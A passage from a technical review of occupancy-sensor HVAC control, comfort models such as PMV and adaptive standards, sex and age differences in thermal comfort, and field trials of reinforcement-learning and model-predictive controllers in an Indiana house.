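Real people move in bursts, so long still spells are probably more common than this formula implies. Sensors miss people much more often during sleep. If a sleeper's movements register once an hour on average, a sensor with a 30-minute time-out will class the room as empty for 61% of the night.

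When a sensor misses someone in a room, the effects differ for lighting and heating. A person at a desk notices immediately if the lights go out and can usually wave an arm to turn them back on. If the heating goes into setback, the room may take an hour to feel cold, and it will still need time to warm up after the person waves.

Occupants still sometimes remove or bypass lighting sensors that hinder their work, according to Feagin and colleagues. This evidence mostly describes what people did to the sensors, not how often the lights went out while someone was present. Feagin and colleagues also cite estimates that between 2010 and 2015 the share of warehouses with occupancy sensors rose from 1% to 34%, while the share of offices fell from 14% to 8%. They interpret the fall as a sign that past performance problems put buyers off. The pattern fits the sensors' main weakness, which is missing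 people who stay still, since office workers usually sit while people in warehouse aisles are usually walking.

Careful setup can recover some of the loss. In one cited study, energy savings rose by an average of 13% in new buildings and 16% in existing ones after technicians properly commissioned the sensors (checked and adjusted them for the space).

### A Texas house with sleeping occupants

In *Long-Term field testing of the accuracy and HVAC energy savings potential*, Pang and Guo (2025) tested an off-the-shelf smart thermostat and several presence sensors in a single-family house in Texas. A separate device recorded when people were actually home. For 20 months, the researchers alternated weekly between ordinary and occupancy-based control and metered the HVAC system's electricity separately.

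During the 2023 cooling season, occupancy-based control saved 1,958 kWh, or 17.6%, and daily savings reached 35% under some conditions. The sensors had an overall accuracy of 83.8%. They detected somebody in 12.8% of empty periods (the false-positive rate) and nobody in 47.4% of occupied periods (the false-negative rate).

Around midnight the false-negative rate was nearly 100% because sleeping people did not move enough for the sensors to detect them. The system therefore treated the house as empty when people were most likely to be home. Pang and Guo report that this significantly compromised thermal comfort.

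It also makes the energy figure harder to interpret. Some of the 17.6% may have come from letting the house warm up around people who were asleep, and an electricity meter can't separate that from savings made while everyone was out. The new control also caused long periods of high electricity demand on summer afternoons, probably because the air conditioner had to remove heat that had built up during setback. This affected comfort too, and could strain a local grid if many homes did the same.

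Tests in a Texas apartment produced milder versions of the same problems. Pang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of HVAC energy savings through occupancy presence sensors*, measured cooling savings of about 15.1%, but residents' thermal comfort rating fell from neutral to slightly dissatisfied. Pang, Smith-Cortez and colleagues (2023), in *Field testing of the energy-saving potential of an occupancy presence sensing system*, found savings of 15.8% between March and July and none in January and February, when the apartment was mostly occupied. Temperatures missed their setpoints slightly more often at night, which the researchers thought might be due to false negatives. The winter result makes sense because most setbacks a sensor triggers in a nearly always occupied home will be mistakes.

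### Why 83.8% accuracy is misleading

Accuracy combines two kinds of error in proportions that depend on how often the building is occupied. Let b be the share of time that somebody is there, m the false-negative rate and f the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = b\,(1-m) + (1-b)(1-f).$$

The Texas figures give 0.838 = 0.526b + 0.872(1 − b), so b is about 0.10. The three rates can all come from the same set of observations only if the house was occupied about 10% of the time.

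That figure is too low for a house where people regularly sleep, because eight hours a night is already 33% of the day. The rates probably come from different sets of observations. They could be consistent if, for example, each sensor's readings were compared with the occupancy of its own room, since most rooms in a house are empty for most of the day. They could also be averages of rates calculated separately for different hours. Either way, 83.8% shouldn't be read as the chance that the thermostat was right about whether the house was occupied at a given moment.

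The more useful quantity for a controller is the chance that a "vacant" reading is wrong, because that reading triggers the setback. It is

$$\frac{b\,m}{b\,m + (1-b)(1-f)}.$$

With occupancy at 10%, the answer is about 6%. If the error rates stay the same and occupancy rises to 60%, it is about 45%:

| Share of time occupied | Accuracy | "Vacant" readings that are wrong | Accuracy of a device that always reports "vacant" |
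|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 6% | 90% |
| 30% | 77% | 19% | 70% |
| 60% | 66% | 45% | 40% |
| 90% | 56% | 83% | 10% |

At 10% occupancy, a device with no sensor that always reported an empty house would be more accurate than the real one. At 60% occupancy, nearly half the setbacks would begin with somebody in the house. This sensor would meet the 10% setback rule from the previous section only in a building occupied less than about 17% of the time.

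Even this calculation overstates the sensor's reliability at night, because it uses an average false-negative rate. When the rate is close to 100%, the sensor reports "vacant" whether or not people are in bed, so a "vacant" reading is almost no evidence that they have left.

The Beijing camera study, published in March 2026, has the opposite base rate. People were present in 85.7% of the frames, so a device that always reported "occupied" would have been right that often. Four of the five camera systems that Qaisar and colleagues tested did worse. The basic detector, YOLOv8, was 81.25% accurate, and 69% of its "empty" readings were wrong. The best system was 88.24% accurate, and 40% of its "empty" readings were wrong. If it had the same error rates in a room occupied 30% of the time, that share would fall to about 5%.

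The two studies also differ in their main type of error, which the 88% and 84% figures don't show. The best camera system missed people in 6% of occupied frames but reported people in 46% of empty ones. In the Texas house, false negatives were far more common than false positives.

In *Quantifying the impact of occupancy sensor errors on energy savings*, Pinheiro, Wang and colleagues (2026) calibrated models of occupancy and sensor error on long-term data from a single-family home in Texas, then ran more than 10,000 simulations across seven climate zones. High accuracy did not guarantee the best results, and a sensor sensitivity between 0.4 and 0.7 gave the best balance of energy and comfort. If sensitivity here means the share of occupied time that the sensor detects, the Texas house's 52.6% would fall within that range, even though its sensors missed people who were asleep. Whether that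 balance is good depends on how much weight is given to discomfort at night.

Such models' energy predictions seem more reliable. Simulations in *Uncertainty Quantification of Occupancy Sensor Errors on Energy Savings and Thermal Comfort*, which also used field data, gave an HVAC saving of 18.27%, close to the 17.6% measured in the Texas house.

### Student bedrooms in Davis

Engineers knew about the problem of sleeping occupants long before the Texas trial. Starting in 2011, the University of California, Davis installed occupancy-responsive thermostats in its residence halls, eventually in about 2,500 rooms. Two papers report the results: Woolley, Pritoni and colleagues (2014), in *Why occupancy-responsive adaptive thermostats do not always save*, and Pritoni, Woolley and Modera (2016), in *Do occupancy-responsive learning thermostats save energy?*

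Each thermostat had an infrared motion detector and a light sensor, with logic to distinguish an empty room from one where people were sleeping at night. Darkness is a sensible clue, since a still, dark room at night may well have somebody in bed. This clue would presumably fail for a student who napped in daylight, or for one who turned off the light and went out for the evening. The researchers were studying energy use and took their occupancy records from the thermostats themselves. A missed sleeper would have been recorded as an empty room, so the trial does not show whether the light sensor solved the problem.

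The thermostats learned how quickly each room could warm up or cool down. When a room seemed empty, they let its temperature drift only as far as they could correct within a set time after someone returned. This limited the discomfort for students coming home, but not for those who had been in the room all along without being detected.

For 13 months, the researchers switched the occupancy features on and off in alternate weeks. Across the 2016 paper's comparisons, cooling energy during term fell by 0.1% to 9.8%, and heating energy fell by 5.8% and 7.9% in the two buildings tested. In summer, when the halls housed occasional conference guests and were never more than 21% full, cooling energy fell by 20.7% in one building and 29.0% in another. An engineering consultant's model had overestimated the term-time savings by a factor of two to ten.

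One reason for the difference is that students' absences were short. When a room returns to its original temperature after a setback, the cooling energy saved equals the reduction in the heat that entered while it was warmer:

$$E_{saved} = \frac{1}{R}\int \left(T - T_{set}\right)dt,$$

where R is again the resistance to heat flow and T<sub>set</sub> the normal setpoint. The integral is the number of degrees the room has drifted, added up over time. In an invented room that starts warming by 1°C an hour, a one-hour absence adds up to about 0.5 degree-hours before recovery starts and a two-hour absence to about 1.9. Doubling the absence nearly quadruples the saving, so several short absences are worth far less than one long one. Woolley and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a simulated room, where recovery used almost as much energy as the drift had saved.

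The other reason was that, in term time, the empty rooms were scattered among occupied ones. Their cooling units hardly ran, but the rooms stayed close to their normal temperature, most likely because the occupied rooms and corridors around them absorbed the heat. If so, the cooling load had only moved to those surrounding spaces. In summer, whole blocks of rooms were empty together and could all warm up.

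This affects how owners judge these systems, because many smart thermostats estimate savings from reduced running time. In Davis, that method would have shown large savings in empty rooms while the building's meter showed very little. An owner who relied on that estimate could accept more discomfort than the real saving justified. In the setback rule's example, if the neighbours cancel nine-tenths of the energy saving, the controller should set back the temperature only when the chance that somebody is in the room is below about 1%, instead of 10%.

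### Offices and headcounts

Occupancy is easier to sense in offices than in bedrooms because people rarely sleep in offices and nearly everyone leaves at night. *HVAC Energy Savings and IEQ for Occupancy-Based Control by Side-by-Side Experimental Study* (IEQ stands for indoor environmental quality) reports a trial of three sensing technologies connected to working HVAC controls. It found average weekly energy savings of 17–24%, and more than 80% of responses on comfort and air quality indicated satisfaction. Daily savings varied with sensor accuracy and the weather.

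Side-by-side tests have the advantage of shared weather, but Pritoni and colleagues advise against comparing rooms that have the new control with adjacent rooms that don't, because of the heat leaks described earlier. The satisfaction figure is reassuring about the group as a whole, but the sensor could still have regularly missed one person's desk.

*A longitudinal field study of sensor-driven occupancy-centric HVAC controls* (Pang, Guo and colleagues, January 2026) reports the largest savings, from a 13-month study of an office building in the southern United States. The system used floor mats that counted people and infrared sensors that detected presence to adjust both temperature and ventilation. Energy use fell by 43.48% on workdays and 55.47% on weekends and holidays, and the researchers found no loss of thermal comfort or air quality.

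The sensors were accurate much of the time, especially when few people were present, but large errors became much more common when occupancy was very high. For temperature control, these errors are probably less harmful than errors at low occupancy. If a system counts 25 people in a room of 30, it still treats the room as occupied and keeps it comfortable, though it may supply too little fresh air if ventilation follows the count. A system that misses the only person in a room sets back the temperature while that person is still there.

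*Performance Evaluation of an Occupancy-Based HVAC Control System in an Office Building* (Lin, Casillas and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial system that counted people with cameras at the lift lobbies of a 12-floor office building in Washington, DC. The system used machine learning to choose when to start each air-handling unit in the morning, but a simple rule to shut units down early. If the count on a floor reached zero after a time of day chosen by the operator, the system waited 15 minutes and then turned the unit off for the rest of the day.

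Cameras that count people at an entrance add those who enter and subtract those who leave, so one missed entry can make a floor appear empty while someone is still working there. Typing, talking or walking around doesn't correct the error, because the camera covers only the entrance. A motion sensor would detect the person within minutes.

The system cut running time by an average of 2 hours 35 minutes per unit per weekday in 2021, when the pandemic had emptied much of the building. Lin and colleagues used a simulation to estimate that it would save 6.1% of the whole building's energy at full occupancy. Nearly half of that saving came from assuming the units would be off from 16:00, two hours before the building's working day ended. That assumption suits a half-empty building much better than a full one. Three staff members gave the system an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, but the evaluation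 did not include the tenants, the people who would have noticed a premature shutdown.

### Why the results differ

Reported savings in these trials range from almost nothing to 55%, and sensor quality explains only part of that range. Some of it comes from measuring savings against different totals. The 6.1% in Washington is a share of the whole building's energy, while the figures for the Texas house are shares of HVAC energy alone. If HVAC used 38% of the Washington building's energy, the global average given earlier, its saving would be about 16% of HVAC energy.

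Savings also depend on the previous schedule. An earlier assessment of the Washington technology modelled savings of 11% and 5% in two other buildings, where the equipment had started at around 3:00 am. Adjusting for a 6:00 am start reduced those savings to about the 3% that Lin and colleagues found for the same measures. A sensor can produce large savings just by replacing a bad timetable, and correcting the timetable would carry no risk of failing to detect occupants.

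Room type affects how much people move and how long they stay away. People in a corridor are mostly walking, while people in a bedroom may lie still for hours, so a sensor's error rate in one is a poor guide to its error rate in the other. How often the space is occupied then determines how much harm the errors do. The Davis halls in summer had many long vacancies and few people to miss. The Texas apartment in winter was often occupied and had few long vacancies, and the system there produced no savings.

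Placement can matter as much as the type of sensor, but few small buildings would get the attention that staff gave to the sensors in Washington. The staff turned and tilted the counters to improve their view and checked the counters' accuracy before the system took control. They also added 50 wireless temperature and humidity sensors after finding that some of the building's existing temperature sensors were inaccurate.

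A deeper setback saves more energy, but it leaves an undetected occupant in worse conditions and takes longer to reverse. Lin and colleagues contrast their system, which mainly changed running times and fan pressure, with Gluck and colleagues' simulation, which allowed the temperature of an empty room to move by 6°C.

*Smarter Buildings, Smarter Savings* (Volent and Vangilder, 2026) describes a California pilot of a system with occupied, standby and unoccupied states. When people seemed to have left for a short time, the system widened the temperature range slightly. Once it classed the space as unoccupied, it reduced airflow and conditioning further. Electricity use fell by 9% in a small office and by a reported 38% in a university building, although the kilowatt-hour figures for the university work out to 36%. Both sites had a history of comfort complaints. Because of concerns about comfort,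 the pilot never used the system's most aggressive energy-saving mode.

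## Comfort experiments and occupant surveys

Even with a correct headcount, a controller needs a target temperature. Many systems set one using Predicted Mean Vote (PMV), a formula that the Danish engineer Ole Fanger created in the late 1960s from people's reports of how warm or cold they felt. PMV estimates the average vote of a group, so even an accurate estimate can be wrong for many of the people in the room.

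### From chamber votes to a formula

Fanger relied on climate chambers, rooms in which researchers control the air and the temperature of the walls. Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, put the number of subjects at 1,396, mainly college-aged students. Subjects voted on how warm or cold they felt, on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). In some of the main tests, according to Bjarne Olesen of the Technical University of Denmark, everyone sat in nearly still air at 50% humidity, in the same light clothing, with the walls at the same temperature as the air. The researchers therefore knew several of the conditions behind each vote that sensors in an ordinary building never measure.

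The formula has six inputs. Four describe the room: air temperature, humidity, air speed and radiant temperature, which is the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces. The other two describe the person: clothing insulation, in units called clo, and metabolic rate, in units called met. One clo is roughly a business suit. One met is the heat that a person produces while sitting quietly, about 58 watts per square metre of skin. The formula combines them as

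$$\mathrm{PMV} = \left(0.303\,e^{-0.036M} + 0.028\right)L,$$

where M is the metabolic rate in watts per square metre. L is the heat the body produces minus the heat it would lose in that room if its skin temperature and sweating were those of a comfortable person. When the two balance, L is zero and the predicted vote is neutral. For light desk work, at 1.2 met, a shortfall of about 19 watts per square metre lowers the prediction by one point.

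Most thermostats measure air temperature, and some also measure humidity. Few buildings measure radiant temperature. Yet according to The Conversation's *Why is it so cold in here*, people exchange more heat by radiation than by convection at the low air speeds typical of offices. Air speed varies from desk to desk, and wall sensors don't detect what people are wearing. Designers instead assume standard values for activity and clothing, which Olesen gives as 1.2 met for office work, 1.0 clo in winter and 0.5 clo in summer. Software can also introduce errors. *Fifty Years of PMV Model* (d'Ambrosio Alfano, Olesen and colleagues, 2020) found that only a few apps for calculating PMV considered all six variables.

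A second formula converts PMV into the Predicted Percentage Dissatisfied (PPD):

$$\mathrm{PPD} = 100 - 95\,\exp\left(-0.03353\,\mathrm{PMV}^4 - 0.2179\,\mathrm{PMV}^2\right)$$

PPD is 5% at a PMV of 0, 10.2% at 0.5 and 26.1% at 1. The curve is the same on the cold side. PPD never drops below 5% because Fanger found no condition that satisfied everyone.

The PPD formula counts as dissatisfied only people who would vote −2 or lower, or +2 or higher, and treats everyone else as content. The reinforcement learning reward described earlier set a PPD limit of 20, which corresponds to a PMV of about ±0.84, so the agent received no penalty for a room whose average occupant felt almost "slightly cool".

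### The formula against people's votes

Cheung and colleagues tested PMV on the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, which has 107,583 records from more than 50 field studies around the world. Of these, 56,771 had both a person's vote and the measurements needed to calculate PMV. The formula predicted the correct category, out of seven, for 34% of the votes. Its predictions were off by 1.02 points on average and explained only 8% of the variation between votes.

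About 41% of those people voted neutral, so always predicting "neutral" would have been more accurate than PMV. PMV was least accurate in the cold. Its predictions of "cold" were right 7% of the time, compared with 14% for picking one of the seven categories at random.

Many of the errors ran in one direction. Across the database, the average vote followed the line

$$\text{average vote} = 0.41 \times \mathrm{PMV} + 0.16,$$

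so a change of one point in PMV went with a change of only 0.41 in how people felt. This matters when a simulation uses PPD to compare controllers. The PPD scores of 7.1% and 9.9% in Yang and colleagues' simulation correspond to steady PMVs of about 0.32 and 0.48. On this line, the difference comes to 0.07 points on a seven-point scale, which no occupant would notice.

Where PMV predicted that people would feel cool or cold, close to 75% of those who rated the conditions found them acceptable, so PPD overestimated dissatisfaction. It underestimated dissatisfaction where PMV predicted a neutral sensation, because 25% found the conditions unacceptable, compared with the 5% that PPD predicts. An optimiser that relies on the formula could therefore use energy to correct conditions that most people accept, and classify a neutral room as comfortable when a quarter of its occupants are dissatisfied.

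The weak step was predicting how warm or cool people felt. When Cheung and colleagues used people's actual votes instead, PPD came within 8 percentage points of the observed share of complaints for votes between −1 and +1. PMV's accuracy varied moderately with building type. It correctly predicted 34% of votes in offices and classrooms but only 25% in homes, perhaps because people at home have more ways to make themselves comfortable.

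Li, Rezgui and colleagues (2020) used a subset of the same database in *Development of an adaptation table*. They kept PMV and proposed a table of adjustments to bring its predictions closer to people's votes.

### The case for PMV

Defenders of PMV can reply that it is unfair to judge a group average by how well it predicts individual votes, and the formula's own assumptions support them. Suppose a group is neutral on average, exactly as PMV predicts, and 5% of its members vote −2 or lower or +2 or higher, as PPD predicts. If the votes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.77 points, and only 49% of people will vote neutral. Cheung and colleagues measured 43% in rooms with a neutral PMV, not far below the 49% expected when PMV is exactly right.

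Cheung and colleagues also tested averages, and that test produced the slope of 0.41. But each of their groups pooled everyone in the database with a similar PMV, from many buildings and countries, whereas a controller needs the average for the people who share one room.

Bad inputs could also explain the shallow slope. Errors in estimated clothing or activity spread out the calculated PMVs without changing how anyone feels, which flattens the line. If the errors had 1.44 times the variance of the true values, even a perfect model would show a slope of 1/(1 + 1.44), or 0.41. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate errors in the model from errors in its inputs, but they argue that a formula is of doubtful practical use if trained researchers in real buildings cannot measure its inputs accurately enough. This objection is stronger for an automatic controller, which usually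 relies on a thermostat and default values.

The model also has a limited scope. BSI's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment*, the British edition of the international standard for PMV, covers healthy men and women in moderate indoor conditions. Van Hoof (2008), in *Forty years of Fanger's model of thermal comfort*, adds that Fanger intended the model for steady conditions in air-conditioned buildings in moderate climates. A controller that lets room temperatures drift during setbacks and then reheats the rooms applies the model outside that scope several times a day.

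### Groups that an average can hide

Even an accurate average can hide a group that is regularly uncomfortable. The best-known dispute about this concerns metabolic rate. In *Energy consumption in buildings and female thermal demand* (2015), Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt argued that the standard values describe an average man and may overestimate women's metabolic rate by up to 35%. They measured the breathing and skin and core temperatures of 16 young women doing light office tasks in a chamber. According to *Researchers suggest office thermostat settings biased against women* (2015), the women's metabolic rates were about 20–32% below the values designers typically use.

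Differences of that size have a large effect on PMV. For someone in summer clothing at 23°C, lowering the metabolic rate by 17%, from 1.2 to 1.0 met, lowers PMV from −0.5 to −1.1 and raises PPD from 10% to 32%.

Joost van Hoof, commenting on the experiment in the same journal, considered 16 people too few to support real conclusions. Olesen objected that the researchers should have measured 16 men in the same way. He also disputed that the standards describe only men, because the chamber studies behind them tested equal numbers of each sex. In one of them, 32 men preferred an average of 25.0°C and 32 women 25.1°C when clothing and activity were the same. The women produced less heat but also lost less heat through evaporation, so the two differences roughly cancelled out.

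If Olesen is right, entering a woman's measured metabolic rate into PMV could make the prediction worse. He describes the rate in the formula as a stand-in for the type of activity. The formula was fitted to votes from both sexes, so it already reflects women's lower heat production, and entering a lower rate would correct for that difference twice.

Even if women and men prefer the same temperature, an office that is 2°C too cold can affect women more. Olesen cites a pooled analysis in which women were more likely than men to express dissatisfaction, by a ratio of 1.74, and were more sensitive to departures from their ideal temperature, especially when conditions were too cool.

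Field evidence from the United States fits this explanation. In *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021) analysed 38,851 survey responses from 435 office buildings. They found that 38% of respondents were dissatisfied with the temperature, nearly twice the 20% that comfort standards allow. Women made up almost two-thirds of the dissatisfied. Even in summer, dissatisfied people were more likely to report being too cold than too hot, and men made only 24% of the summer complaints about cold.

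The headline result, that women were 1.8 times as likely as men to be dissatisfied, is an odds ratio. If 30% of men were dissatisfied, an odds ratio of 1.8 would mean that about 44% of women were, roughly one and a half times the men's share.

The survey may not represent American offices, since participation was voluntary for both buildings and occupants, and 45% of the surveys came from California. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also collected 16,791 geolocated Twitter posts about cold offices from between 2010 and 2019. Among posts where the researchers could infer the writer's sex from a name, women wrote 66%, though they made up an estimated 55% of American users. Women's posts increased in summer, while men's increased only in winter. The researchers used only search terms about cold, so they cannot tell from the posts how many people were too hot.

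Olesen attributes most of the difference between the sexes to clothing, because women dress for summer while some men still wear a suit and tie. Parkinson and colleagues reply that there is little evidence of meaningful differences in summer office clothes, and that the usual explanations treat women as the problem when the building is too cold. Both sides agree that offices are overcooled in summer. Olesen cites a study of 100 office buildings that averaged 22.9°C in summer and 23.4°C in winter, the reverse of what the standards recommend. PMV calculated with summer clothing would have predicted that people in those offices felt cool, so much of the harm probably came from ignoring the model or entering the wrong clothing values.

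### When a correction makes someone worse off

A controller that raised the temperature wherever many women work would make some of them less comfortable. In *A sex/age anomaly in thermal comfort* (2021), researchers matched questionnaires from Sydney office workers with measurements taken at the same time and place. Women aged over 40 and up to 50 felt neutral at 20.7°C, compared with 22.4°C for everyone else. They felt warmer, were dissatisfied more often and wanted more air movement. The sample included 1,359 workers, according to the University of Sydney's *Turn down the heat* (2021). The researchers suspect that menopausal symptoms such as hot flushes are the cause, but they grouped the women by age and plan to study women with and without symptoms.

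*We Can Send A Man To The Moon* (New, Gormally and colleagues, 2021) describes a design workshop with 13 women aged 47 to 60 at Lancaster University in England. Ten of the women wrote down a problem for an imagined device to solve. Of these ten, five described being too hot and four described a lack of control. The researchers recruited partly through a menopause support group, so these numbers do not measure how common these problems are.

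The workshop is better evidence of why discomfort can stay hidden. All 13 women worked in shared offices. Several worried about disturbing colleagues, and one felt guilty about asking to open a window. Another had asked for a window seat because of her symptoms but had not been given one. Some wanted a display of how everyone else in the room felt, so they could tell whether the room was hot or only they were. A controller that treats a lack of complaints as comfort would class these women as satisfied.

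*Influence of Work on Andropause and Menopause* describes an online survey of 476 women in Australian higher education. Those who could control the temperature reported slightly milder menopausal symptoms, although this kind of survey cannot show that control was the cause.

Differences between men's and women's temperature preferences may also vary from place to place. A survey in Qatar, *Reshaping Smart Energy Transition* (2021), found that men preferred workplaces at 22–24°C and women preferred them below 22°C. A model that learned a correction from American offices could move the temperature in the wrong direction in Qatar.

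*Thermal comfort and older adults* (van Hoof and Hensen, 2006) raises similar doubts about whether a model built on students is accurate enough for older people. New and colleagues cite a chamber study that found little difference between eight younger and eight older adults, but all 16 were men.

### Adaptive models

Adaptive comfort models start from the observation that people adjust to the weather by changing their clothes, their windows and their expectations. As van der Linden, Loomans and Hensen, in *Adaptive thermal comfort explained by the Fanger model*, explain, they tie the desired indoor temperature to the temperature outdoors. ASHRAE's version, for buildings without mechanical cooling where people can open windows, is

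$$T_{comfort} = 17.8 + 0.31\,T_{out},$$

where T<sub>out</sub> is an average of recent outdoor temperatures in °C. After a spell averaging 15°C, the target is 22.5°C, and after one averaging 25°C it is 25.6°C. ASHRAE expects about 80% of people to accept temperatures within 3.5°C of the target.

The model needs so little data that any controller with a weather feed can calculate it, but it assumes people can adapt. One Lancaster participant said that staff in her air-conditioned office were not allowed to open doors or windows, and others had to dress formally for meetings. An adaptive target of 25.6°C could save energy in a building where people can open windows and wear light clothes, but could be miserable in a sealed office with a dress code.

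The adaptive model also gives everyone in the building the same target. The Sydney women and their colleagues experienced the same weather, yet their neutral temperatures differed by 1.7°C.

### Personal models and the data they need

A personal comfort model predicts one person's responses from that person's history. The inputs can include room conditions, clothing, skin temperature and heart rate. Cheung and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models were far more accurate than PMV. Liang and colleagues warn that the sensors and modelling can be expensive, and that they need expert maintenance.

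A simple calculation shows why data can be scarce. Suppose one person's votes at the same temperature have a standard deviation of σ = 0.8 points, and each extra degree raises the average vote by b = 0.3. To estimate that person's neutral temperature with a standard error of ε degrees takes about

$$n = \left(\frac{\sigma}{b\,\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

votes. For ε = 0.5°C, that is 28 votes. At one vote per working day, collecting them takes almost six weeks, during which the season and the person's clothes may change.

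The calculation treats b, the person's sensitivity to temperature, as known. If b also has to be estimated, good temperature control makes this harder. In a room whose temperature varies with a standard deviation of only 0.5°C, 28 votes give an estimate of b with a standard error of 0.3, which is as large as b itself and too large to distinguish a sensitive person from an indifferent one. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 256 votes, or deliberate changes in temperature that some people would find uncomfortable.

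A new occupant hasn't cast any votes, so the model usually starts with the average for a group of other people and moves towards the person's own votes as they arrive. If neutral temperatures vary between people with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, the person's own votes should get a weight of about n/(n + 3.2) after n votes. Someone whose neutral temperature is 1.7°C below average, like the typical woman in the Sydney age group, would still have a target about 0.9°C too warm after three votes and 0.4°C too warm after ten. This method works less well if the group was unlike the new occupant, as American office workers might be for someone in Qatar.

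Recent work on learning controllers leaves largely open whether a system trained on one person would suit another. Liang and colleagues, for example, trained and tested their 2025 system on about a month of records from a single home. Another shortcut is to have a language model simulate the occupant and supply the missing comfort votes. In a 2026 review, Neubauer and colleagues consider such simulated occupants suitable only for research until someone validates them.

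Systems can also learn from what people do, for example by recording thermostat changes instead of asking about comfort. But people who feel the same may act differently. *The effect of biological sex on cool seeking behavior* reports that women sought cooling more than men did at comparable rises in body temperature. The Lancaster women often felt hot and did nothing. A model trained on actions would treat the women in the first study as more sensitive to heat and might miss the Lancaster women's discomfort entirely.

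Even accurate personal models would not settle what temperature to set in a shared room. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 541 studies and named "personalization versus negotiation" as one of four tensions. If one person is neutral at 20.7°C and another at 22.4°C, a single thermostat can split the difference or favour one of them. Better prediction would measure their disagreement more precisely without resolving it. Desk fans, separate zones and relaxed dress codes, which the University of Sydney researchers suggest, reduce the conflict by letting people in the same office have different conditions.

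### What a controller can infer from air temperature

Many controllers receive only an air temperature reading. The table gives PMV and PPD for five people whose thermostats all read 23°C, at 50% humidity. The air speed is 0.1 metres per second and the surrounding surfaces are at 23°C unless the table gives a different value.

| Person | PMV | PPD |
|---|---|---|
| Winter clothes (1.0 clo), desk work (1.2 met) | +0.3 | 7% |
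| Summer clothes (0.5 clo), desk work | −0.5 | 10% |
| Summer clothes, desk work, air speed 0.2 metres per second | −0.8 | 19% |
| Summer clothes, desk work, surfaces averaging 20°C | −0.9 | 23% |
| Summer clothes, sitting quietly (1.0 met) | −1.1 | 32% |

The predictions span 1.4 points even though the thermostat reading stays the same. A controller that assumed winter clothes would calculate a predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) of 7% and report that the room is comfortable, but the same formula gives 32% for someone in a thin shirt.

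Cheung and colleagues tried predicting votes from air temperature alone. With cut-offs they chose by engineering judgement, the predictions were right 35% of the time, about as often as PMV with all six inputs. A machine learning method that searched for the best cut-offs reached 43% by labelling every temperature from 18 to 30°C as neutral, so in most offices it would predict the same vote all year. It was only about two percentage points more accurate than predicting "neutral" every time.

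Air temperature is more informative at the extremes. At 60°F (about 16°C), the overnight setback described earlier, PMV is about −1.2 even for someone doing desk work in winter clothes, and much lower for someone lightly dressed. A controller can therefore use the thermostat reading to enforce minimum and maximum temperatures in occupied rooms. To choose between 22°C and 24°C for a particular person, it needs information about their clothing and activity, or direct feedback from them.

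## Trials of learning and predictive controllers in occupied buildings

Even a controller that estimates occupancy and comfort well has to act through a real thermostat, a network connection and equipment with its own software. Simulations tend to leave these out, and few advanced controllers are tested outside simulation. In July 2026, Otoo, Lu and colleagues reported in *AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality* that only 8 of 130 studies had reached a real building or a test bed. They mark one of the eight, a family home, as a BOPTEST case. BOPTEST is a software framework that simulates buildings, so the true number may be seven. Several of the others were experimental rooms or houses.

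A few trials did take place where people were living or working. One of the most detailed comes from a single house.

### Two controllers in an Indiana house

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran each method for about a month in the same occupied house in West Lafayette, Indiana. They knew of four earlier field tests of reinforcement learning in homes, which had lasted a total of 43 days.

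The house dates from the 1920s and has 208 square metres of floor space. A heat pump warms it, with electric resistance heaters as a much less efficient backup. The occupants wanted 18°C from midnight to 6 am and 20°C for the rest of the day. Once an hour, the controller planned the next 24 hours and sent the thermostat a new setpoint, rounded to the nearest half degree. A fixed rule stopped both controllers from choosing a setpoint below 17°C.

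Both controllers used the same simple heat-balance model of the house. For MPC, an engineer fitted the model to old data and did not update it afterward. The RL controller first learned from a month of records to imitate the existing heating control. Once it was running the heating, it used each day's results to adjust both its model of the house and the weight it gave to comfort.

To compare days with different weather, Mulayim and colleagues fitted a line to each controller's daily electricity use:

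$$E = \beta\,(T_{out} - 9.8),$$

where E is in kilowatt-hours, T<sub>out</sub> is the day's average outdoor temperature in °C and β is negative. For every degree below 9.8°C, the heating used an extra 5.25 kWh a day under ordinary control, 4.29 under MPC and 4.14 under RL. The ratios of these slopes give the savings: 18.1% for MPC, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 30.9%, and 20.9% for RL, with an interval of 2.6% to 38.3%. The difference between the two controllers is far smaller than the uncertainty (p = 0.80), so the trial cannot rank them.

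Some of the savings came from keeping the house colder. When the researchers compared days by the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which excludes savings from a colder house, both savings shrank and the smaller one became the larger, although the gap between them was again too small to be meaningful.

| | Ordinary control | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
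| Average PPD | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Saving, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |

The occupants' schedule averages 19.5°C, so ordinary control kept the house a little warmer than they had asked and RL kept it more than a degree colder. Based on the fitted lines, on a day when it is 0°C outside, ordinary control would use about 16% less electricity if it held the house at 18.3°C instead of 19.9°C. A cheap programmable thermostat that followed the occupants' schedule would save about 4%.

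The two controllers also ran in different winters, MPC in 2022–23 and RL in January and February 2025. The ordinary-control days come from the same winter as the MPC days. After the researchers removed days with missing data or interruptions, 23 days remained for each advanced controller and 65 for ordinary control. Adjusting for temperature does not account for anything else that changed between the two winters, such as how much the occupants cooked or how often they were out.

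### Three reports of discomfort

Occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable. They did so three times during the RL month: on the second day, on 13 February and on 15 February.

The first report came from the learning period. When the RL controller took over, it gave almost no weight to temperature errors and let the house get quite cold for the occupants. The researchers had set it to update every two hours on the first day instead of once a day, and the weight rose quickly. Mulayim and colleagues say that the controller adapted within one or two days, which is fast for RL.

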